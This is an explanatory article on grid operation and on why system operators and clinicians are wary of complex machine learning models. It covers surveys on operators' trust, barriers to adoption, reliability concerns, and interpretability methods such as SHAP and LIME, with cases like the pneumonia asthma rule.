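# Why grid operators distrust complex machine learning, and which reliability concerns are real

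## What do grid operators do, and where would machine learning help them?

An electric grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines and substations that brings electricity to homes and businesses. A system operator, which can mean either the organisation or the person on shift, keeps the grid balanced and within its physical limits in real time. At PJM, whose grid supplies about a fifth of the United States, control room staff tell power companies when to raise or lower generation, watch the high-voltage lines for overloads and continuously work out what could go wrong next.

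Machine learning programs derive their predictions from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some system operators already use machine learning for forecasting, and engineers have proposed it for much of the other work in the control room. Many people who run grids, and many who run hospitals, call the more complex models unreliable. They object that nobody can interpret the models, that nothing guarantees their performance, that they fail on unfamiliar data, that their training is fragile and that they are overconfident. How much each of these faults matters depends on what the model is used for.

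### Balance and limits

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers consume at every moment. Operators track this balance by frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional generators on one grid all turn in step. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

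A generator fails somewhere on a large grid nearly every day, and the grid's frequency starts to fall. The spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall for the first few seconds. Governors, devices that work like a car's cruise control, then feed more energy into those generators, which stops the fall but does not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Over the next minutes, a central program called automatic generation control restores the frequency by sending raise and lower signals to power stations. If the shortfall in power is too large for these measures, relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds, which is called load shedding. Without it, NERC explains, the frequency could collapse completely.

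Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place and needs local control. PJM's transmission manual (2026) sets normal limits for its 345-kilovolt equipment at 95 and 105 percent of that voltage. Voltage can collapse over a wide area if it falls too low, while high voltage endangers equipment and causes generators to disconnect to avoid damage.

Excess voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Europe's transmission operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a feedback loop. Generators that had been holding the voltage down disconnected, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.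 Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop this type of failure.

Heat limits how much current a power line can carry. Current warms the line, and the surrounding air cools it, but more slowly on a hot day. An overheated line stretches and sags, and if it touches a tree, it short-circuits and switches off. PJM therefore keeps 16 sets of line ratings for different air temperatures, eight for daytime and eight for night. On a hot evening, air conditioners increase the flow on a line while the warm air lowers its limit.

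When a line switches off, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees that their owner had allowed to grow too close. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, their loss set off a cascade of failures on the smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron and overloaded another large line. Once that line failed, at 16:05:57, the installed protection was unlikely to stop the spread. The blackout affected eight states and Ontario. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* cites some estimates that it cost $6 billion or more.

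### One evening in the control room

Take an invented line, A, which feeds a city on an evening when the air is still 35°C at seven o'clock. At that temperature it can carry 1,000 megawatts continuously and 1,150 in an emergency. Above 1,300 megawatts, a threshold that PJM calls the load dump rating, the danger is immediate. A second line, B, runs roughly parallel, and if B fails, half of its power shifts to A. (Real ratings use a slightly different unit, which makes no difference here.) Under PJM's default rules the operator would face these deadlines:

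| Actual flow on line A | What the operator may do | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 to 1,150 MW | Anything short of load shedding | 15 minutes |
| 1,150 to 1,300 MW | Anything, including load shedding | 15 minutes |
| Above 1,300 MW | Anything, including load shedding | 5 minutes |

Work on that evening begins well in advance with the load forecast. Forecasters estimate demand from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption, first for the next day and then in finer steps for the next few hours. PJM's software also uses the forecast temperature to choose each line's ratings, so a weather forecast that is too cool leads to underestimates of demand and overestimates of what the line can carry. Dispatchers can switch to the ratings for the actual temperature if the line's owner agrees. Suppose the afternoon forecast puts the seven o'clock flows at 840 megawatts on A and 560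 on B.

By seven the operator has measurements. PJM's *Markets & Operations* page reports data from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds. Some meters will give wrong readings, and others will give none. State estimation combines the readings into one consistent picture by finding the voltages across the network that best fit all of them. It can also fill gaps. PJM accepts a line with no working meter if the meters around it are almost perfect. Tonight the estimate is 900 megawatts on A and 600 on B, about 7 percent above the forecast.

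Both lines are within their limits, but operators need a power flow calculation to find out whether the grid is safe. This calculation gives the voltages and line loadings for a given pattern of generation, demand and connections. It is necessary because electricity spreads over every available path according to physical law, so operators cannot simply send it down a chosen line.

Contingency analysis repeats that calculation with one piece of equipment removed each time. It checks whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion, which requires it to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. ISO New England's *What We Do* describes a run every few minutes that covers thousands of components, and NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017) sets out a requirement to assess both present conditions and possible failures at least every 30 minutes. If B were lost, line A would carry 900 +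 0.5 × 600 = 1,200 megawatts, 50 over its limit. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the grid already violates N-1. PJM's dispatchers would have 30 minutes to correct such a violation, without shedding load.

One way operators can reduce the flow is to turn down a cheap generator on the far side of the line and turn up a more expensive one near the city. If each megawatt moved this way cuts the flow A would carry after losing B by 0.4 megawatts, the operator has to move 125 megawatts to cut it by 50. Optimal power flow automates the choice by searching for the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's physical limits. Its security-constrained form also requires that those limits hold after each contingency.

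Another remedy is to reroute power by opening or closing circuit breakers, which usually costs far less than paying generators to change their output. But there are too many options for operators to try them all. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) reports that RTE, the French transmission operator, can act on more than 30,000 breakers. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), RTE's operators explore solutions mostly by hand, guided by experience, and check each in a simulator.

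Machine learning has its clearest appeal here because the established calculations are sound but slow. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, reports that security-constrained optimal power flow takes so much computing that ERCOT has to limit what it studies in real time. Computation also limited Donnot and colleagues when they searched six months of French grid history for useful remedies. They had to use a simplified safety test because the one operators use, which removes every line in turn, would have needed 10,000 times more computation.

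### How a model learns, and when it is complex

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the formula's outputs come close to the known answers in a collection of past examples, such as thousands of evenings with recorded weather and demand. Developers hold back some examples as test data, because a model can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on others. They might train a forecasting model on data from 2022 to 2024 and test it on data from 2025. A prediction is the model's output for a new input. The term also covers outputs that aren't about the future, such as the flow on line A if B were to fail now.

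The simplest common model is linear regression. For evening demand in the city, it might be demand = 2,000 + 60 × (temperature − 20). The formula shows that each extra degree adds 60 megawatts, and anyone who knows the city can judge whether that is plausible. A decision tree is also easy to follow because it is a series of if-then questions that lead to an answer. Tree ensembles combine many trees, often hundreds, which makes them more accurate but harder to follow. ERCOT forecasts how much energy remains in the grid's batteries by averaging several methods, most of them tree ensembles, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather.

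A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Even a small network has many parameters. One with 100 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 20,301. Donnot and colleagues trained networks on simulated cases to imitate power flow calculations and predict the flows after an outage. On grids of moderate size, such a network typically ran about 100 times faster than RTE's own simulator.

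Those methods all learn from examples with known answers, whereas reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each result and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. For grid control, the trials should run in a simulator, because nobody would let a program test actions on a live network.

A model is complex, in the sense that matters to operators, if it has too many interacting parameters for a person to follow its calculation. Deep neural networks and large tree ensembles are complex in this sense, but a regression with five terms or a decision tree with three questions is not. A power flow calculation for a whole country isn't either, even though it involves far too much arithmetic to do by hand. Each of its equations expresses a physical law and each of its numbers belongs to a particular line, generator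 or load, whereas a weight in the middle of a neural network usually corresponds to nothing an engineer could inspect.

### Four levels of authority

*An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), an article from the US national laboratory PNNL, quotes power engineer Yousu Chen, who says operators want tools that help them understand the present state of the grid, predict what comes next and then recommend what to do. Each step gives the software more influence over the grid. The consequences of a machine learning error vary greatly across four levels of authority: forecasting, screening cases, recommending an action, and closed-loop control, in which equipment carries out the output without a person's approval.

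The afternoon forecast for line A was an error at the lowest level. It implied that the line would carry 840 + 0.5 × 560 = 1,120 megawatts after the loss of B, safely below 1,150, so the operator left a power station near the city switched off. Contingency analysis, which works from measurements, still revealed the problem at seven o'clock. But some stations take hours to start, so by then it was too late for the cheaper remedy and the operator had to pay for a quicker one. A bad forecast usually costs money and leaves the operator with fewer options, but customers lose power only if something else also goes wrong.

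A screening model picks out the possible outages that look dangerous and sends them to the full power flow calculation. Missing a dangerous outage is much worse than raising a false alarm, which only wastes a little computing time. If the model wrongly clears the loss of B, no one checks it further. If B then fails, the flow on line A jumps to 1,200 megawatts, and the operator has 15 minutes to bring it down, by cutting off part of the city if necessary. On most evenings B does not fail, so the mistake leaves no record to learn from.

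Suppose next that a model recommends opening a breaker, which would relieve A but overload a third line. In the design Donnot and colleagues proposed, a conventional simulator tests every suggestion before a dispatcher sees it, so this one would only waste a few moments. Without that check, a hurried operator might accept it and overload the third line while trying to prevent an overload that might never have happened. Marot and colleagues also worry that staff who rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose the expertise they need when the software fails. They want operators to keep responsibility for the final decision.

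Under closed-loop control, the breaker opens without the operator's approval. The operator learns of the mistake from the overload alarm, when the 15-minute or 5-minute limit is already running. Grids have long used closed-loop automation, such as automatic generation control and remedial action schemes, which make a prearranged response to a particular failure. These systems follow narrow rules that engineers wrote and can check. PJM puts each new remedial action scheme through a series of committees and normally waits at least 90 days between publishing the details and putting it into service. After that, PJM treats the loss of a line followed by the scheme's failure as a double contingency and takes no precautions against it. A learned controller in the same role would have to be reliable enough that operators don't prepare for its failure.

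Hospitals face a similar choice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert program computes a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in a patient's record and notifies a clinician when the score passes a threshold. The clinician then examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or antibiotics, so the program has roughly the authority of a screening or recommending tool on the grid. A missed case can delay treatment, which can be fatal, while false alarms take up clinicians' attention and may lead to unnecessary drugs. Unlike a grid operator, the clinician has no simulator in which to try the treatment first.

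## Do grid operators really distrust machine learning?

Many operators are wary of machine learning, but few reject it. In surveys, people who work on grids call the tools risky but still want more of them. They cite poor data, missing skills and old software as obstacles at least as often as the models themselves.

### Risky, but not to be avoided

NERC asked about trust most directly, in a survey published in a November 2024 white paper. Of the respondents, 41 percent agreed that the tools are "incredibly risky", but only 3 percent thought operators should avoid them at all costs. Fifty-three percent said they would know when a tool had given a bad answer.

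Operators can consider a tool very risky and still want to use it. Control room staff switch high-voltage lines every day, which is also risky, and they manage the risk with procedures. The 53 percent is harder to interpret, because bad answers are easier to spot in some tasks than in others. A bad demand forecast becomes obvious within hours, once actual demand is known, but when a screening model misses an outage, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. So the errors that operators can catch most easily are usually the least harmful.

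NERC received only 47 responses, all from people who chose to reply. Even with a random sample, the 41 percent would have a margin of error of at least 14 points either way, and volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, which the margin of error doesn't account for. Some respondents must have skipped the question about avoiding the tools, because one person in 47 would round to 2 percent and two would round to 4 percent. The reported 3 percent was almost certainly one person. The survey is decent evidence that outright rejection is rare among those who replied, but it can't show whether a third or a half of North American operators think the tools are very risky.

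### Forecasting and everything else

What people already use is a different kind of evidence from what they say they trust. Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, report a survey of about 110 experts who use or develop machine learning for grid operation. Just over half worked for system operators and utilities, and the rest were vendors and academics. They rated eight possible uses:

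| Use | Not relevant or low priority | Medium or high priority | Already in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand and small-scale generation | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| Risk assessment | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Grid monitoring | 27% | 65% | 8% |
| Simulation | 36% | 57% | 7% |
| Market management | 36% | 57% | 7% |
| Operations processes | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| Reporting assistance | 45% | 49% | 6% |
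| Unplanned emergencies | 35% | 60% | 5% |

Forecasting is far ahead, for several reasons besides trust. Cremer and colleagues describe it as a mature technology that utilities can buy off the shelf. It also suits machine learning unusually well, since each day provides a new example and its correct answer. And a forecast has the lowest of the four levels of authority, so operators can start using one without giving up any decisions.

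Emergencies are at the other extreme. Sixty percent of the experts gave them medium or high priority, but only 5 percent had a model in use. It is tempting to blame distrust for that gap, and distrust may well explain part of it. But reporting assistance, which can hardly black out a city, was almost as rare, at 6 percent. If fear of errors were the main obstacle, the harmless uses should have spread first. (Language models have since made reporting assistants much easier to build, so that particular figure is probably out of date.)

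All of these figures are older than they look. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, seems to describe the same survey. It dates the survey to late 2022 and early 2023 and counts 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, from 26 countries. The sample probably overstates adoption, because the participants already work with machine learning. An academic who ticks "already in use" may also mean something different than a control room manager would.

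Tools with more authority seem to have still been rare two years later. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools to reach a control room, gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they choose which to use.

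### Newer surveys, mostly of other people

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show plenty of enthusiasm for AI, but little of it comes from people who work in control rooms. National Grid Partners (2025), the venture capital arm of a large utility, surveyed 166 people who lead innovation at utilities around the world, and 96 percent called AI a strategic focus. That is roughly what one would expect, since the respondents work in innovation and the company running the survey invests in AI start-ups. Unreliable models were not among the four obstacles they cited most: a shortage of talent (66 percent), data privacy (65 percent), high costs (64 percent) and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems (39 percent).

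In a survey reported by S&P Global (2026), IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies had ambitious investment plans for the following year despite mixed results from their existing AI projects.

*Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (Yin, She and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people in the power field, of whom only ten were engineers in industry. Three quarters had used AI in at least one project in the previous two years. The most common barriers were a lack of background knowledge (48 percent), inadequate hardware (40 percent) and trouble setting up the software (29 percent). However, the question was about obstacles people meet before they run a model, which left little room for doubts about the model's output. In free-text answers, respondents asked for evidence of reliability, along with realistic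 data and affordable computing. The survey also served to justify a training course, so it concentrated on problems a course could solve.

NERC's 47 responses are still the most direct evidence on trust, despite their weaknesses, because none of these newer surveys focused on the people who would have to act on a model's output during a shift.

Like grid operators, many doctors use AI but have concerns about it. The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 US physicians in November 2024, and 66 percent said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38 percent in 2023. The most common use was paperwork such as billing codes and visit notes (21 percent), while 12 percent used AI to help with diagnosis. Of those surveyed, 35 percent were more enthusiastic than concerned, 25 percent were more concerned than enthusiastic, and the rest felt both equally. As on the grid, use has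 grown fastest where mistakes are easiest to correct.

### What utilities were saying in 2026

In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever" (Khan, 2026). Khan also warns that caution must not turn into paralysis, and sees a role for AI in planning outages, improving forecasts, assessing the health of transformers and training operators. PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool developed with Google's Tapestry project, to review developers' applications to connect new power stations, including whether they have proved that they control the land. A mistake in this review can cause delay and extra work for staff, but it can't immediately overload a line.

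Utilities that use AI for equipment inspection have somewhat different priorities. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* covers a 2026 engineering conference panel with speakers from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company. Matthew Rogers of Dominion wanted AI built into the mapping and asset management systems that staff already use. Erin Henley of Duquesne Light put "repeatability over accuracy", because consistent results give field workers confidence. The panelists also wanted to know why a program has flagged a defect before a utility sends out a crew. The panel is weak evidence about control rooms because an AI vendor's co-founder moderated it and the discussion was mostly about inspections.

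Henley's preference makes sense for inspections. Crews can learn to allow for a program that always misses the same kind of rust, but not for one that spots a cracked insulator in one photograph and overlooks it in the next. Repeatability alone is a poor standard for a control room, though, because a screening model could wrongly clear the same dangerous outage every evening and still be repeatable.

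*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that wider use of AI is also limited by uneven outputs and by outputs that nobody can audit. One expert said that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why. Most of this is a record-keeping problem, because a utility can save a model's inputs, outputs and exact version however complex the model is. Only explaining why the system acted as it did depends on whether a person can follow its calculation.

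Regulators have also warned that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). CIGRE makes a related point with an example from finance, where the World Economic Forum has raised concerns about too much reliance on technology and too little human judgment. This kind of dependence is a separate problem from faults in a model, and it may even grow as models improve.

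### Which barriers are about reliability?

One way to sort these complaints is to ask whether each would remain if the model were always right. A shortage of data scientists would remain, and so would an old control system that can't exchange data with new software. These organisational barriers can stop a good project, but they are no reason to think a model would fail once installed.

ERCOT's 2025 review attributes slow adoption of machine learning "partly" to poor interpretability, explaining that power engineers rely on their knowledge and experience and may hesitate to trust a recommendation when they can't see how the model reached it. But its table of eight barriers to using more machine learning does not include interpretability. The table lists organisational priorities, cost, data quality and access, the work of building and tuning models, staff skills, limits on cloud computing,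 computing infrastructure and data security.

Most of those obstacles would remain even with a perfect model. ERCOT has traditionally hired people for their experience with power systems, and few of its staff are prepared to develop machine learning applications, although they have access to suitable software. NERC's cybersecurity standards restrict ERCOT's use of cloud services, where other industries do much of their heavy computation, and buying its own supercomputers would be expensive. The US energy regulator, FERC (2026), has approved revised standards that allow virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers. Allowing virtualization does not by itself permit moving critical systems to a commercial cloud.

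European operators have similar problems. In Cremer and colleagues' international survey, 65 percent of respondents reported poor data or no reliable way to link different data sources. Forty percent reported difficulty connecting new tools to old systems, and the same share struggled to standardise access to data. Half saw scattered interest across departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. ENTSO-E and DSO Entity's *TSO-DSO Challenges & Opportunities for the Digital EU Electricity System* (2025), a joint report from Europe's transmission and distribution operators, names data quality, standardisation and access as fundamental barriers to digitalisation in general, so a utility would have to deal with them even if it never used machine learning.

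Data problems can be organisational, as when the records exist but belong to another department. But if the records are wrong or leave out important conditions, the model will learn the wrong thing, which is a reliability problem. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access, and thinks fixing this should be its top priority. Tuning is also partly a reliability problem. ERCOT expects to have to retune models continuously because the grid keeps changing, sometimes very fast, which implies that a model trained on last year's grid may not suit this year's.

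Reliability can still matter a lot even though people mention it less often than organisational barriers, because those barriers come earlier in a project. Staff at a utility that can't bring its data together will complain about data, since they never get far enough to ask whether a dispatcher should believe the result. As utilities solve these early problems, more of them will probably face the question of trust.

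### Who answers for a mistake?

Liability is a separate issue from reliability and organisation. Suppose the operator on the hot evening opens a breaker because a model recommended it, and part of the city loses power. Someone then has to divide the blame among the operator, the employer and the company that supplied the model, and knowing that the model is right 99 times in 100 doesn't settle how. An operator who followed an approved procedure can cite it in their defence, even if the model would have been a better guide.

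This gives a cautious organisation a reason to avoid a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. It may also account for some of the demand for explainable models. A manager might want an explanation in order to catch the model's errors before anyone acts on them, or to have something to show an investigator afterwards. Good records and a clear division of responsibility would do much to meet the second need without making the model more accurate.

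### The five reliability concerns

Five concerns remain that are about how the models themselves behave:

- **Interpretability:** nobody can follow a complex model's calculation from input to output, so nobody can check its reasoning as an engineer would check a power flow.
- **Guarantees:** developers can measure how often a model was right on test data, but they usually can't promise that its error will stay within a limit for every input it might receive.
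- **Unfamiliar data:** a model that is accurate in conditions like those it trained on may be badly wrong in others, such as a record heatwave or a rebuilt network.
- **Fragility:** a small change in the training data, the random numbers used in training or the input can produce a noticeably different answer.
- **Overconfidence:** a model may report much more certainty than its record justifies, which leaves the operator without a warning when it is wrong.

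## Does it matter that nobody can read the model?

Engineers who are uneasy about an unreadable model can instead build one that someone who knows the field can follow from input to output. Or they can keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Only the readable model shows the actual calculation. A post-hoc explanation describes some aspect of the complex model's behavior, usually which inputs mattered most, and it can be wrong even when the model's output is correct.

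A readable model doesn't have to be tiny. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no single definition of a readable model can cover every field, but that designers usually constrain the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts already know, such as physical limits. *Beyond the Neural Fog* (Pineda, Pérez-Ruiz and Morales, 2024) does this for optimal power flow. Its method looks up past situations with similar demand, estimates a likely solution from them and replaces the power flow equations with straight-line approximations around that point. Ordinary optimisation software then solves the simplified problem. An engineer can see which past cases the method used and which line or generator limit stops the cost from falling further. In tests on four standard networks, the method was about as accurate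 as a neural network.

### How SHAP divides up a forecast

SHAP is one of the best-known post-hoc methods. Lundberg and Lee built it on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Shapley values come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between one prediction and the average prediction.

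Suppose a model forecasts a city's evening demand from the temperature and the type of day. For simplicity, there are only four kinds of evening, all equally common:

| | Weekend | Weekday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 1,900 MW | 2,100 MW |
| Hot | 2,500 MW | 3,100 MW |

The average forecast is 2,400 megawatts. The forecast for tonight, a hot weekday evening, is 3,100, and SHAP has to divide the extra 700 between the heat and the day of the week.

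SHAP does this by revealing the inputs one at a time and averaging over whatever is still unknown. If the heat comes first, the average for hot evenings is 2,800 megawatts, so heat adds 400. Revealing that it is a weekday then adds the remaining 300. In the opposite order, the average for weekdays is 2,600, so the weekday adds 200 and heat adds 500. The order matters because heat raises demand more on weekdays, when offices also need cooling. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 450 megawatts to heat and 250 to the weekday.

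For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Each S contains |S| inputs, and v(S) is the average forecast when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is what input i adds to the average forecast once the inputs in S are known. With two inputs, the first bracket is always one half, so heat gets ½ × 400 + ½ × 500 = 450.

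Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each input a share and add up the shares, only this one has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means the shares add up to the gap being explained, and missingness means an absent input gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input adds more, its share can't fall.

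The number of averages doubles with each added input, from four with two inputs to more than a billion with 30, so software approximates the shares instead of calculating them exactly. It often does this by assuming that the inputs vary independently, which they rarely do on a grid. If the model also took the month as an input, the averages could include a 35°C evening in January. The training data contained no such evening, so the model's forecast for one is worthless, but it would still affect the explanation of tonight's forecast.

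Even exact shares depend on which evenings the forecast is compared with. Tonight's forecast is 300 megawatts above the average for other hot evenings, and in that comparison all of the difference is attributed to the weekday and none to heat, although neither the model nor the evening has changed. Both explanations are correct, but an operator who doesn't know which comparison the software made could easily misread them. Neither shows whether the forecast is accurate, since heat's original share would still be 450 megawatts if demand turned out to be 3,400.

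*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) introduced a different approach, LIME, which fits a small, readable model around a single prediction. LIME generates many inputs close to the original, collects the complex model's predictions for them and fits a linear formula with a few terms. For tonight's forecast, it might find that each extra degree adds about 40 megawatts when the temperature is near 35°C. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the sampling adds uncertainty, so a second run on the same forecast may give a different explanation.

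Despite these weaknesses, post-hoc explanations can expose serious faults. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model of 500 decision trees that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 92.4 percent of the test data right. LIME removed words one by one and measured how the prediction changed, which showed that the model relied on a quirk of the dataset and would have failed on ordinary documents. The test data had the same quirk, so the accuracy score did not reveal the fault.

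### Do the explanations stay the same?

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much explanations change when the training data changes slightly, using 25 public datasets on subjects from bike rentals to cancer genetics. For models that predict a known answer, they compared 14 ways of ranking the inputs by importance, including Shapley values and the built-in rankings of linear models and tree ensembles. They split each dataset at random into training and test data 100 times, training the models and recording the rankings each time.

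One of their measures, average overlap, runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they find the share of inputs that two rankings have in common in the top one, top two, top three and so on, then average those shares. If one ranking is temperature, hour, humidity and the next is temperature, humidity, hour, the shares are 1, ½ and 1, so the score is 0.83. If the next ranking is instead wind, temperature, price, the score is 0.28.

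Most rankings were unstable, and overall they were notably less stable than the predictions they were meant to explain. In one genetics dataset, a method that shuffles each input of a random forest to see how much the predictions worsen scored above 0.9 for stability, while all the others scored below 0.3. Different methods also often disagreed about the same data. Only two datasets showed a significant link between accuracy and stability, and in at least one of them the link came from neural networks that did badly on both. Simple models were not always the most stable.

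Each new split also produced a new model, so two different rankings could both be correct descriptions of their own models. If temperature and humidity usually rise together, for example, one model may rely on temperature and the next on humidity, and both may forecast equally well. The study is strong evidence against treating an importance ranking as a fact about the world, such as that humidity drives demand, but weaker evidence that the rankings misdescribe any particular model. Gan and colleagues also left out LIME and time-series data, which makes up much of the data on a grid. They added up Shapley values over the whole training set, whereas an operator would want an explanation of tonight's forecast.

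Unstable explanations would still be a practical problem for a utility that retrains its models often. Dispatchers might see the reasons given for forecasts change from month to month while the forecasts barely moved, and they couldn't tell whether the grid had changed or only the model.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the most accurate model, a neural network, was never used on patients. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that uses a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier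 than a random patient who survived.

The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

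The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as low risk too. So they chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

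Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. It adds up one curve for each of 46 inputs, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, and a doctor can look at each curve separately. It was at least as accurate as a random forest. The asthma pattern reappeared, and this time a doctor could delete the term or redraw it by hand. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule-based system had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the neural network had probably learned them. The researchers' fear of hidden faults seems to have been justified.

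The curves also exposed problems in the data. The heart rate curve looked odd because the dataset contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal reading as zero.

Reading a model doesn't always tell you how to correct it, though. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as neutral, when it greatly increases the danger for patients who stay at home. The data can't show by how much, because most patients with asthma went to hospital, so doctors have to supply the number themselves.

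A model can learn the same kind of error from grid records. Suppose operators always start an extra power station near the city when the temperature passes 35°C. The records will show few overloads on the hottest evenings, and a model trained on them may predict little risk of overload in extreme heat. Developers can largely avoid this by training on simulated outages in which nobody intervenes, as Donnot and colleagues did, but this doesn't protect a model that learns from past operating decisions.

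### Is a good record enough?

Rudin argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. She points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race could match the scores of a program that doesn't. ProPublica's model therefore couldn't show whether COMPAS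 uses race.

Rudin also objects that people can't easily combine an unreadable model's output with information the model lacks. A dispatcher who hears that a large factory has closed for the day can subtract its consumption from a simple regression's forecast. With a neural network, the dispatcher doesn't know whether the forecast already reflects that morning's drop in demand, and might count it twice.

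She denies that readability usually reduces accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. Part of her evidence comes from a project that used cable records going back to the 1890s to predict electrical failures across New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about where it came from, which improved the predictions significantly.

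There are reasons to trust a model besides its explanations, such as a long record of correct answers. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations, but she then concludes too quickly that nobody can trust the model.

Medicine routinely relies on a treatment's track record without a full explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing quite why it works. A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from coming back, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Opponents of a readability requirement conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a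 less accurate model because it is readable can lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that they consider such a preference a possible "lethal prejudice".

They also interpret the asthma case differently. The data could show who dies under existing care, and the models were right about that. The mistake would have been to use them to decide who would be safe at home. Every patient's outcome reflects the treatment they received, so the problem goes far beyond asthma, and a doctor who reads the model will notice only the distortions that look strange. This diagnoses the fault well, but someone still had to discover that the data didn't match the question, and in the 1990s the researchers did so by reading a rule.

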